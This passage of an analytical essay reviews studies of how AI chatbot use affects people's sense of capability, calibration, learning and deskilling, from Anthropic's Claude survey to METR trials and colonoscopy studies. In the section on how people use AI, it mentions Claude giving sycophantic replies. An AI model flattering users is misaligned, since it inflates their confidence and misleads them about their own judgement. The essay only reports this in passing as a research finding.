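The questionnaire covered life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge and how capable people felt. Among the 624 people who answered both times, only capability showed a statistically significant change. Its average fell by 0.09, from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Among those aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27, three times as much. Agreement fell most for the statement about building new knowledge and skills. Anthropic suspects that people felt they were still progressing, but more slowly than before.

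This result and the Vesela survey's could both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. A person who started using AI in 2024 might feel much sharper than they did then but slightly less capable than they did in March. The survey questions also differed, and someone can feel able to take on bigger challenges at work without feeling that they think clearly.

The fall is uncertain because only 28% of the March participants answered in September. Anthropic compared the same 624 people's ratings in both months, so the fall can't have come from capable people leaving the sample. But it may not hold for the 1,568 who didn't return. If their ratings rose by an average of just 0.04, there was no fall across the whole original group. If people left because they had stopped liking Claude or felt worse, the true fall could have been larger.

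There was also no comparison group of people who don't use Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that many young people start a course or a new job in September, which could make anybody feel less capable for a while. Giving the same questionnaire to young people who use no AI would have shown whether their ratings fell too. Within the sample, changes in how much people used Claude did not explain the decline.

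Anthropic wrote the survey questions itself. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, puts their internal consistency, a measure of how well a person's answers to questions on the same subject agree, between 0.60 and 0.69. Researchers usually hope for at least 0.70. In Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, said it would have been "fairly easy to employ psychometrically validated measures". Allem also doubted whether the results apply to other people. The participants were paying, active customers, so the sample excluded anyone who had cancelled because Claude was making them lazy.

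Anthropic has as much commercial interest in its results as Gray Sky AI has in those of the Vesela survey. A company that sells access to a chatbot benefits from a finding that heavy use does no harm. Anthropic still reported a fall in capability and a high rate of skill loss among its youngest customers, and it published appendices that let outsiders see where the study is weak.

### Do the same people report gains and losses?

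The other surveys suggest that AI has both sharpened and dulled some users, so the Vesela results may not describe two separate groups. It is hard to tell from published totals how many users belong to both.

In the Elon survey, 39% of users felt overly dependent on AI for answers, but only 8% said their critical thinking had become worse. If every user was asked both questions, at least 31% felt overly dependent without thinking that AI had damaged their critical thinking. Some of them may have been among the 42% who reported an improvement, but the two groups could also be entirely separate, because 39% and 42% add up to less than 100%. Since 51% had felt lazy and 52% said AI had made them keener to learn, at least 3% must have reported both.

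In Anthropic's skill interviews, 80% of people had gained or improved a skill and 29% had handed one over, so at least 9% had done both. Those who had gained a skill felt more capable overall, but those who had lost one or handed one over did not feel significantly less capable than others. Anthropic suggests that people have started to count what AI can do as part of what they can do. For example, a programmer whose coding has become rusty can still finish the work with AI, and so has no reason to feel less capable.

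An earlier set of interviews, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, suggests the same. In December 2025, 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries talked to an AI interviewer, and Anthropic concluded that hope and alarm "coexist as tensions within each person". One Israeli lawyer saved time by having AI review contracts but wondered whether this meant losing the ability to read alone. I would not use these interviews to estimate how many people feel both, though, because the interviewer's set questions covered what people wanted and didn't want from AI, which invited almost everyone to voice both.

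Gray Sky AI asked the same 800 people about sharper thinking and skipped learning, so it could answer the question for its own respondents by publishing how many said yes to both. If people who had skipped learning were just as likely as the rest to feel sharper, that would fit Anthropic's finding that losing a skill barely affects people's opinion of their abilities.

### Does it matter more how people use AI, or how much?

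Gray Sky AI holds that how people use AI matters as well as how often, but its published figures aren't enough to test this. Anthropic's study is the best available comparison, and its results clearly support the view that how people use AI matters.

On Claude's ordinary chat service, users' minutes, active days and conversations had almost no relationship with any of the four wellbeing scores. Even the heaviest 1% of users did not score significantly lower, although that group was small. Intentionality, Anthropic's term for using AI on purpose and under control rather than out of habit, was associated with wellbeing. In March, 86% of participants called their AI use a deliberate choice, 76% felt in control of how much they used it, and 38% said they sometimes used it from habit.

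A correlation measures the strength of such a link. It is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together in perfect step. Faisal reports that intentionality has a correlation of 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capability and 0.17 with life satisfaction. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 13% for self-knowledge and about 4% for capability, so most of the differences between people have other sources.

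The comparison with amount of use is also a little unfair. Wellbeing and intentionality were both measured by questionnaire, while amount of use came from Claude's records. People who tend to rate themselves highly will do so on both wellbeing and intentionality, which creates a correlation between the two but doesn't affect the minutes logged. When Anthropic allowed for this tendency, intentionality's links with self-knowledge and relationships held up reasonably well, according to 虎嗅, but its links with capability and life satisfaction weakened. Capability is the score closest to the subject of the Vesela survey, so intentionality's advantage over amount of use is least secure on the score most relevant here.

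Another problem is that all the participants were active customers. A study of people who all smoke twenty to thirty cigarettes a day would find little relationship between smoking and illness, because it would have no non-smokers and few light smokers. Anthropic's sample was more varied than that, but it left out people who rarely or never use AI. Faisal also cites a Harvard-led study that linked daily AI use to a 30% higher likelihood of moderate depression. That study used a different sample and method, but it also doesn't show whether AI use causes depression or depressed people use more AI.

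An experiment avoids some of this by changing how much people use AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others and spent more time with people. They were still less lonely two weeks after going back to AI. Most participants had used AI mainly for productivity, not company, and some said that during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

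So how much people use AI can affect them even if heavy and light users look similar in a survey. Perhaps people with busy, sociable jobs use AI a lot, which would hide a modest harm to their relationships. However, the experiment measured loneliness and social contact, and did not test whether a break from AI improves people's thinking.

The other difficulty for Gray Sky AI is that "how people use AI" covers several habits, and the findings about them don't all favour the company's view. One result that does is that people in Anthropic's study who felt more capable had received fewer sycophantic replies from Claude. This is about the closest any of these surveys comes to the finding about challenge, although an AI can avoid flattering people without challenging them. People who felt resigned to AI, as some of the reluctant students may, also scored lower on wellbeing than those who felt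 it extended their abilities.

But the people who felt most capable were also more inclined to hand tasks to Claude than to work through them with it. Anthropic (2026) found something similar in its June report on AI and the economy, where the people who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their work, including their pay and job security. According to Gray Sky AI, having AI do the work should leave people worse off. Confident people may delegate more, and people with high incomes can afford both better coding tools and a more comfortable life. Or delegation may let people take on larger projects, which makes them feel capable whether or not their own skills have grown. Either way, people can delegate deliberately, and delegation was associated with more skipped learning in one of these surveys and greater confidence in another.

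## Can people tell whether AI has sharpened their thinking?

To say whether AI has sharpened their thinking, people have to remember how well they used to think, judge how well they think now and work out how much of any change came from AI. Memory may be the weakest part, because hardly anyone has a record of how clearly they reasoned in 2024. People who expect AI to have helped them may remember their earlier thinking as worse than it was. Judging AI's contribution is also difficult. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that people misremember what they created with AI and what they created alone. When either the idea or its elaboration, but not both, had come from AI, people were about as confident in wrong memories of the idea's source as in right ones. People who can't tell whether an idea was theirs will also struggle to say how much AI has improved their thinking.

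Most of the research concerns how well people judge their present performance, which a test can check.

### How to measure calibration

Calibration is how well people's confidence in their answers or abilities matches their accuracy or ability. If a well-calibrated person is 70% sure of each of a hundred answers, about seventy will be right. In the invented example below, a woman answers 20 questions and says how sure she is of each answer.

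| How sure she was | Answers | Right answers if well calibrated | Actual right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| All answers | 20 | 15 | 12 |

She was overconfident by three questions, but she was right more often when she felt surer. Psychologists measure this separately from overconfidence, by pairing each of her right answers with each of her wrong ones and counting how often she was more confident in the right one. With ties counting as half, she scores 60%. Someone whose confidence had nothing to do with being right would score 50%, and someone who always felt surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones would score 100%.

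Overconfident people can still be correct about whether they have improved. Suppose the woman takes a similar test a year later, expects 18 right answers and gets 15. Her expected and actual scores have both risen by three, so she is as overconfident as before but right about how much she has improved. She would be wrong about her progress only if the two scores had changed by different amounts.

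### What daily users know about AI

Daily AI users are more confident than adults overall that they understand AI. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. When respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right on average, and all adults got 48%.

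Daily users made up 27% of the adults, so they raised the overall figures. Among the other adults, about half claimed to understand the basics, and the average score was still about 48%. Daily users were therefore about 30 percentage points more likely to claim understanding, and scored one or two points higher.

The 82% is a share of people and the 49% a share of questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure overconfidence. Someone can understand the basics of a subject and still fail half of a hard quiz. This quiz may well have been hard, since anyone who had to choose between "accurate" and "inaccurate" would get about 50% by guessing. The comparison between daily users and everyone else is more informative. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author, concluded that use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". That may be right, but people who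 are already comfortable with technology are also more likely to take up AI, and the respondents were another opt-in sample.

### Reasoning with ChatGPT

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested people's reasoning rather than their knowledge of AI. They gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. Participants solved 13 problems on average, compared with 9.5 in a large earlier sample without AI, so ChatGPT did help. But they overestimated their scores, believing on average that they had solved 16.5.

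A second experiment added a group without AI and offered a bonus for accurate estimates. People with ChatGPT solved 13.3 problems and thought they had solved 17.1. People without it solved 9.7 and thought they had solved 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by almost four problems, so AI can't be the whole reason for the error. The gap between the groups' estimates (3.5 problems) was about the same as the gap between their scores (3.6).

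However, the second experiment's results don't include a comparison between life with AI and life without it, which the Vesela respondents had to make. Participants in the first experiment did make such a comparison, estimating that they would have solved 11.6 problems unaided. By that estimate, ChatGPT had added 4.9 problems to their score, but they beat the earlier sample by 3.5. The two samples were made up of different people, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that people exaggerate how much AI adds.

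Part of the participants' error was in overestimating ChatGPT rather than themselves. They thought it would have solved between 17 and 18 problems alone, but it averaged 13.7 when the researchers tested it. About three-quarters of the prompts largely repeated the question. Someone who pastes in a problem and accepts the reply can estimate their score only by guessing how good ChatGPT is.

The survey compares one group of users with another, so it also matters whether people who rate themselves highly do better. In these experiments they did, but only slightly. Among people using ChatGPT, estimated and actual scores correlated at about 0.33, so they shared roughly 11% of their variation. On the pairing measure from the invented example, participants averaged 62% with ChatGPT and 61% without it.

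### When the AI is wrong

ChatGPT got about two in three of the law school problems right, so trusting it was often sensible. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) wanted to study misplaced trust. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. The text that language models learn from rarely mentions such details, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, made up wrong answers almost every time.

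The 3,132 participants in the five experiments were asked six of these questions and could always say they didn't know. In the first experiment, people without AI said they didn't know on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared without anyone requesting it, the shares were 35% without AI and 1% with it. Participants with AI answered more questions, but where no money was at stake they got 9% of all the questions right, compared with 28% for participants without AI.

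One experiment also measured people's confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of the participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for saying they didn't know.

| Group | Average confidence | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, no money at stake | 30 | 28% |
| Without AI, money at stake | 38 | 33% |
| With AI, no money at stake | 76 | 10% |
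| With AI, money at stake | 74 | 17% |

Without AI, people's average confidence was close to their success rate. With AI, they got far fewer answers right, but their confidence roughly doubled when money was at stake and became two and a half times as high when it wasn't.

The money made people consult the AI a little less and get more answers right. It barely affected how often they said they didn't know, perhaps because the researchers explained the payments only once. In the next experiment, the researchers added a reminder to every question, and people with AI said they didn't know on 8% of questions instead of 2%. People without AI who got the same reminders said so on 41%. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI affects people's willingness to use their own judgement more than their ability to use it, since a small payment restores some of that willingness. AI didn't weaken the effect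 of the payments, though they had expected it to.

These experiments exaggerate how badly AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions it would get wrong. If the AI had been right three times in four, a confidence of 76 would have matched its accuracy almost exactly. Three stronger models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiments also tested trust more than thinking, since nobody can work out the colour of a turtle they don't remember. But they do show that a fluent answer can make people feel sure whether or not it is right. Someone who gets such answers all day might easily mistake that confidence for clearer thinking.

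### What difference does AI make?

Daily users seldom see how they would have managed without AI. Programmers in a trial by the research group METR worked both with and without it, and still misjudged its effect. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 experienced developers through 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer.

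The developers judged their work reasonably well in general. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged AI's contribution. Experts in economics and machine learning did even worse, predicting time savings of almost 40%.

The tools have improved a good deal since then. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, in which tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both margins of error are wide enough to include no effect. METR thinks the real savings were larger, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The 18% is close to the saving the original group wrongly believed in, so a developer who held that belief throughout could have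 been wrong in early 2025 and roughly right a year later.

People make a similar mistake with small tasks. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, compared predicted and actual times on tasks such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. People expected AI to save them 56 seconds per task, and it saved about 8. They predicted their unaided times fairly well, but they thought working with AI would take half as long as it did. Using AI didn't correct the mistake. People first assigned to use it were more inclined afterwards to think it was faster, even on easy tasks, where it slowed people down by ten seconds on average.

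But in another experiment, experience with AI seems to have helped people judge its effect. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic, some with AI and some without, and then tested everyone without it. Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher. Their estimates of how much AI had changed their scores were close to the measured effect on average, while students who had studied without AI overestimated how much it would have helped them.

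That is the best evidence here that people can judge how AI affects their thinking. But it concerns an average, which can be right even if half the students guessed far too high and the other half far too low. The students were also judging the effect of a single study session on a short test, whereas Vesela respondents had to sum up everything since their first conversation with a chatbot.

### How capable people feel without the AI

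People who say their own thinking has become sharper presumably mean that they would think better even without the chatbot. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) comes close to testing this. In its experiment, some people got AI help with a game scored in discs, and then everyone played without it. Those who had earlier had help rated their success in the unaided round higher than those who hadn't. But people who had used the standard AI held only 0.25 more discs per game, which could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence that people felt better at the game than that they had improved, though the margin of error leaves room for a real improvement of about one disc.

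AI users don't always overrate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of six questions they would get right on a final test. They beat their predictions by an average of 0.9 of a question in the group without AI and 0.5 in the group with ordinary AI help, a difference that could be due to chance. People tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones, which may be why these participants underestimated theirs and those who took the law school problems did not.

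The gap between 76% and 48% could reflect a real difference even if both groups overrate themselves, provided they do so equally. But if being challenged makes people feel sharper without making them sharper, the gap could be an illusion. Gray Sky AI could partly answer this by including five or six reasoning problems in its next survey. The results would show whether people who feel sharper reason better now, but not whether they have improved.

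### Reporting an act and reporting an ability

People are probably better at reporting what they did than at reporting how their abilities have changed. In the METR trial, the developers themselves reported how long each task took, and Becker and colleagues used those reports to calculate that AI had slowed them down. Yet the developers believed that AI had saved them time.

The Vesela figures on skipped learning are more credible than those on sharper thinking, because respondents only had to remember one occasion when they could have learned something and let AI do it instead. To judge whether their thinking was sharper, they had to compare their present mind with an earlier one. Some will still have answered the question about skipped learning wrongly. Not learning something leaves little to remember, so people may have forgotten occasions, in which case the true shares are higher than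 58% and 22%. Others may have been unsure whether it counts as skipping if they had never meant to learn the thing.

People may remember being challenged by an AI fairly well if it changed their mind about something important. The headline result combines reports of such events with people's judgements of their own ability, which are less reliable.

People can find it hard to report even their actions when these are small and frequent. One group in the study by Yu and colleagues said they would prefer to use AI on 33% of simple tasks. Another group, who had the tasks in front of them and a chatbot available, used it on 47%. This was a failure to predict behaviour rather than remember it, but it suggests that people use AI without much thought. If so, they may also forget some of the everyday tasks they have given it.

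### Can people learn to judge themselves better?

Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to be enough for people to judge how well they perform with it. In both experiments with law school problems, participants who claimed more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores slightly more, though the correlation was small, at about 0.2. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, who worked on the study, says that AI literacy can be very technical and is "not really helping people actually interact fruitfully with AI systems". Participants rated their own AI literacy, so those who overrate their test scores may also overrate their technical knowledge.

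A lesson in a specific skill worked better in *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* (2025), in which students were taught to use a chatbot as a tutor instead of asking it for solutions. Before the lesson, their confidence in writing prompts had no clear relationship with how well they wrote them. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.54, so the more confident students tended to be more skilled, though the sample was small. Average confidence also rose to 4.6 out of 5, so the students may have learned how they compared with one another while still overrating themselves.

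Getting advice from AI may weaken people's otherwise reasonable self-assessment. Participants in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) were generally more confident when they had given more complete answers. In the paper's first study, this link was weaker among people who had asked the AI for advice. Each participant dealt with only four cases, so the researchers could measure the link across the group but not for any one person. Participants may also have asked for advice on the cases they already found hardest to judge.

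People may judge AI's effect on their own work better if they know that others have misjudged it. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more valuable AI had made their work, and its own employees gave lower estimates than any other subgroup. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff lowered their estimates because they know about the 2025 trial. They may have lowered them too far, because AI tools have improved since the trial, or AI may help less with the kind of work they do.

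The usual training in calibration depends less on AI. People answer a batch of questions, say how sure they are of each answer, and find out how often they were right. Daily life rarely offers this feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot how to handle a quarrel with a sister sees only one outcome, and never learns what would have happened if they had worked it out alone.

### Feeling clearer about a decision

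Some respondents may have meant something by "sharper" that no reasoning test would detect. A person who has agonised over a job offer for weeks might talk it through with a chatbot and feel clear about what they want. They have gained something even if they would score the same on a logic problem, and they are the best judge of whether they feel clearer.

People can feel clear about a decision and still make a bad one. The people who accepted wrong answers about films also felt sure, and a chatbot that flatters its user can produce the same feeling. The researchers could look up the answers about the films, but a person weighing a job offer may not find out whether they chose well until they have spent a year in the job.

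## Does handing tasks to AI mean learning less?

It is easier to check whether someone has learned a skill than whether they made a good decision, because researchers can take the AI away and test them. Several teams have now done this. Their experiments are relevant to the Vesela figures for skipped learning that Lagonsin reported, which were 58% among the people who had handed over the most tasks and 22% among the lightest users. They are also relevant to Chick's comparison of an unused ability to a wasting muscle.

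Relying on AI can keep people from learning a skill or make them lose one they have, and both harms are easy to confuse with the milder one of being briefly out of practice. Suppose an American who rents a flat in Madrid has AI write every email to the landlord. They may never learn Spanish. If they learned it at school, they may forget so much that they would need lessons to get it back. Or they may still know Spanish well but be so used to help that they write slowly and badly when the chatbot is down, then recover by the end of the week. Researchers call losing an existing skill deskilling, and some medical researchers call failing to acquire one never-skilling. The Vesela respondents who had skipped learning something were reporting never-skilling, while Chick's muscle comparison is about deskilling.

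Researchers can't distinguish these three outcomes with a single test given just after people lose access to the AI. They also need to measure people's ability beforehand and again some weeks later, and few studies have done both.

### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

The best-known experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students different kinds of help with mathematics, and reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which the journal PNAS published in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran for four 90-minute sessions in about fifty ninth- to eleventh-grade classrooms. In each session, students solved practice problems on material their teachers had already covered, then sat an exam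 without notes, textbooks or AI.

One group practised with only their notes and textbook. Another also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but followed instructions written with teachers' input and gave hints instead of solutions.

| Group | Practice results, compared with textbook group | Exam results, compared with textbook group |
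|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The 17% is a share of the textbook group's grade, so if that group averaged 60 out of 100, the GPT Base group averaged about 50. Contractor and Reyes, who compared the results of many such experiments, put the loss at 0.19 standard deviations. With a loss that size, an average student in the GPT Base group would have outscored about 42% of the textbook group, instead of half.

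Students often asked GPT Base for the solution and copied it. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, adds that they didn't think they had learned any less. Students with GPT Tutor more often attempted the problem themselves or asked for help with it. They did more than twice as well as the textbook group in practice, but no better in the exam. A student using either chatbot who judged their progress by their practice results would have greatly overestimated it.

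The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment shows that students got less out of a revision session, not that they left school knowing less mathematics. They missed practice that the textbook group got, but they probably hadn't lost anything they already knew.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a comparable experiment with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the full, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

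The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had run into and fixed more errors. AI didn't save a significant amount of time on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

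Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
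| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI. The twelve in the bottom three averaged 33%. The two highest scorers had handed over the coding as completely as the people who pasted in the answer and moved on, so it is possible to have AI do the work and still learn from it. But two people is a very small sample, and all 24 chose how to use the AI, so those who asked questions may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with.

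Shen and Tamkin also told participants to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat $150. Someone who has to maintain the code for the next year has more reason to learn how it works, so the learning loss may be smaller in an ordinary job. But even people told not to use AI can find it hard to resist. In two early trials on another recruitment platform, between a quarter and a third of the participants who weren't allowed AI used it anyway.

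The programmers who worked without AI rated their own learning higher than those with AI rated theirs, and they had learned more. The programmers judged their learning more accurately than the Turkish students did, perhaps because the programmers were adults who had learned many such libraries before. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so had little to gain from the result.

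### When people learn more with AI

In a study by Contractor and Reyes, undergraduates learned more about an unfamiliar topic when they could use ChatGPT. A week later, without AI, they were still 5.1 percentage points ahead of students who had studied without it, about three-quarters of their original lead.

Both groups studied for almost the same total time, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching for information. As in the programming experiment, results depended on what students asked the AI to do. About half of those who used ChatGPT mostly had it explain things, and about a third had it do the work. In the first session, essays from students who had it do the work were much better than those from students without AI, by 0.54 standard deviations. When everyone wrote a second essay unaided, the lead shrank to 0.02. Students who had asked for explanations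 barely led in the first session (0.05) and did somewhat better in the second (0.22), though chance could explain that difference.

Contractor and Reyes also collected 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments and compared them with their own. On average, AI raised learning by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The Turkish result was one of the negative estimates. The gains often came from experiments in which AI acted as a coach. In one, a tutor built around the course textbook raised exam results by 0.34 standard deviations.

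That average is probably too favourable for the people in the Vesela survey. Many of the experiments tested AI designed to teach, and nearly all the participants were there to learn. Someone who asks ChatGPT to sort out a spreadsheet usually just wants it done. The experiments suggest that this person could learn from the task by asking a few questions afterwards, but they don't suggest that the person will ask them.

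### Do people lose skills they already have?

Most of the direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

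The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). Allowing for the margin of error, the six-point fall could be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. If doctors tended to switch the AI on when they expected to find something, for example, the patients examined without it would have fewer adenomas, even if the doctors' skills hadn't changed. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had recorded, but they couldn't adjust for expectations that doctors hadn't recorded. The season or some other change at the centres could also have contributed.

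A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
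| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the colonoscopies without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish doctors may have got used to having the screen marked for them, and might have recovered once they stopped using AI altogether. An earlier study that Pedersen and colleagues cite found that doctors move their eyes less when the system is on.

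The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. AI also didn't help these doctors find more polyps while it was on. Perhaps they paid it little attention, which would make them unlikely to come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors had about a year and a half of extra practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one did only 14.

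Training with AI might even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors, some of whom had learned colonoscopy with AI and some without. Those who had learned with AI got better results when they later worked independently, but with so few doctors, one gifted trainee could account for much of the difference.

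All of this concerns software that points at things on a screen. For chatbots, the most often cited study is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Kosmyna and colleagues used scalp electrodes to record people's brain activity while they wrote essays. They called the supposed harm "cognitive debt". According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), the metaphor comes from programming, where since 1992 "debt" has meant the trouble a team stores up by releasing immature code to save time.

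In a four-month study, Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays in three sessions, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no help. They reported that activity in different parts of the brain was least connected in the ChatGPT group, whose members also felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. The former ChatGPT users still seemed less engaged.

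In a commentary on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that a study of this kind needs about 159 participants. They also found that Kosmyna and colleagues had run up to a thousand statistical analyses of the brain recordings without clearly explaining how they chose them or accounted for false positives. The brain measure counts the connections that are stronger in one group than in another, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean weak activity. The paper also gives conflicting results for the last session. In one place, it reports that the people who had given up ChatGPT quoted their essays more accurately than those who had just started using it, and in another place, that they quoted them less accurately.

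Even if every figure were right, the study wouldn't show that anyone had lost a skill. The ChatGPT group had not written an unaided essay in the earlier sessions, so there was nothing to compare their last one with. They had also missed three rounds of practice. It is hardly surprising that people couldn't quote an essay that ChatGPT largely wrote. Those who used a search engine could quote theirs about as well as those who had no help.

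Chick may still be right that skills, like muscles, weaken without use. People forget languages they stop speaking, and the same probably happens to skills they hand to AI. But these studies don't show how quickly that happens, or how much practice would prevent it. Someone who lets AI write most of their letters but still writes a few each month may lose very little.

### Worse without the AI, but for how long?

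People can do worse without AI after using it for only 15 minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments. Some participants worked through a series of problems with a chatbot that already had the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone, any of which they could skip without penalty.

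| Experiment | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed people who were bad at fractions from the group without AI, while similar people in the AI group could stay in by copying its answers. The second experiment tested everyone on simple fractions before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance.

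In that second experiment, 61% of the people with AI used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the last problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Those who had AI but didn't use it solved 89%. Leaving the AI unused can't have made them better at fractions than people without it, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. By the same reasoning, some of the people who asked for answers would have done badly anyway. The groups didn't differ significantly on a test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems, so it could have missed differences in ability.

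Adults who learned fractions at school don't forget them in fifteen minutes. Only the people without AI had just warmed up on eleven problems. Liu and colleagues also suggest that after a run of instant answers, working something out feels like more effort. Both effects could wear off by the evening, but nobody tested the participants again. Their pay also didn't depend on their answers, so they had little reason to push themselves.

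Logic puzzles are closer to what people do in their own time. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, and then alone again. They asked more often when asking cost less, and those who asked did worse in the last round. The paper links the poorer results to using AI in place of one's own reasoning, rather than to how often people used it. This is close to Gray Sky AI's own view, but here too participants chose whether to ask.

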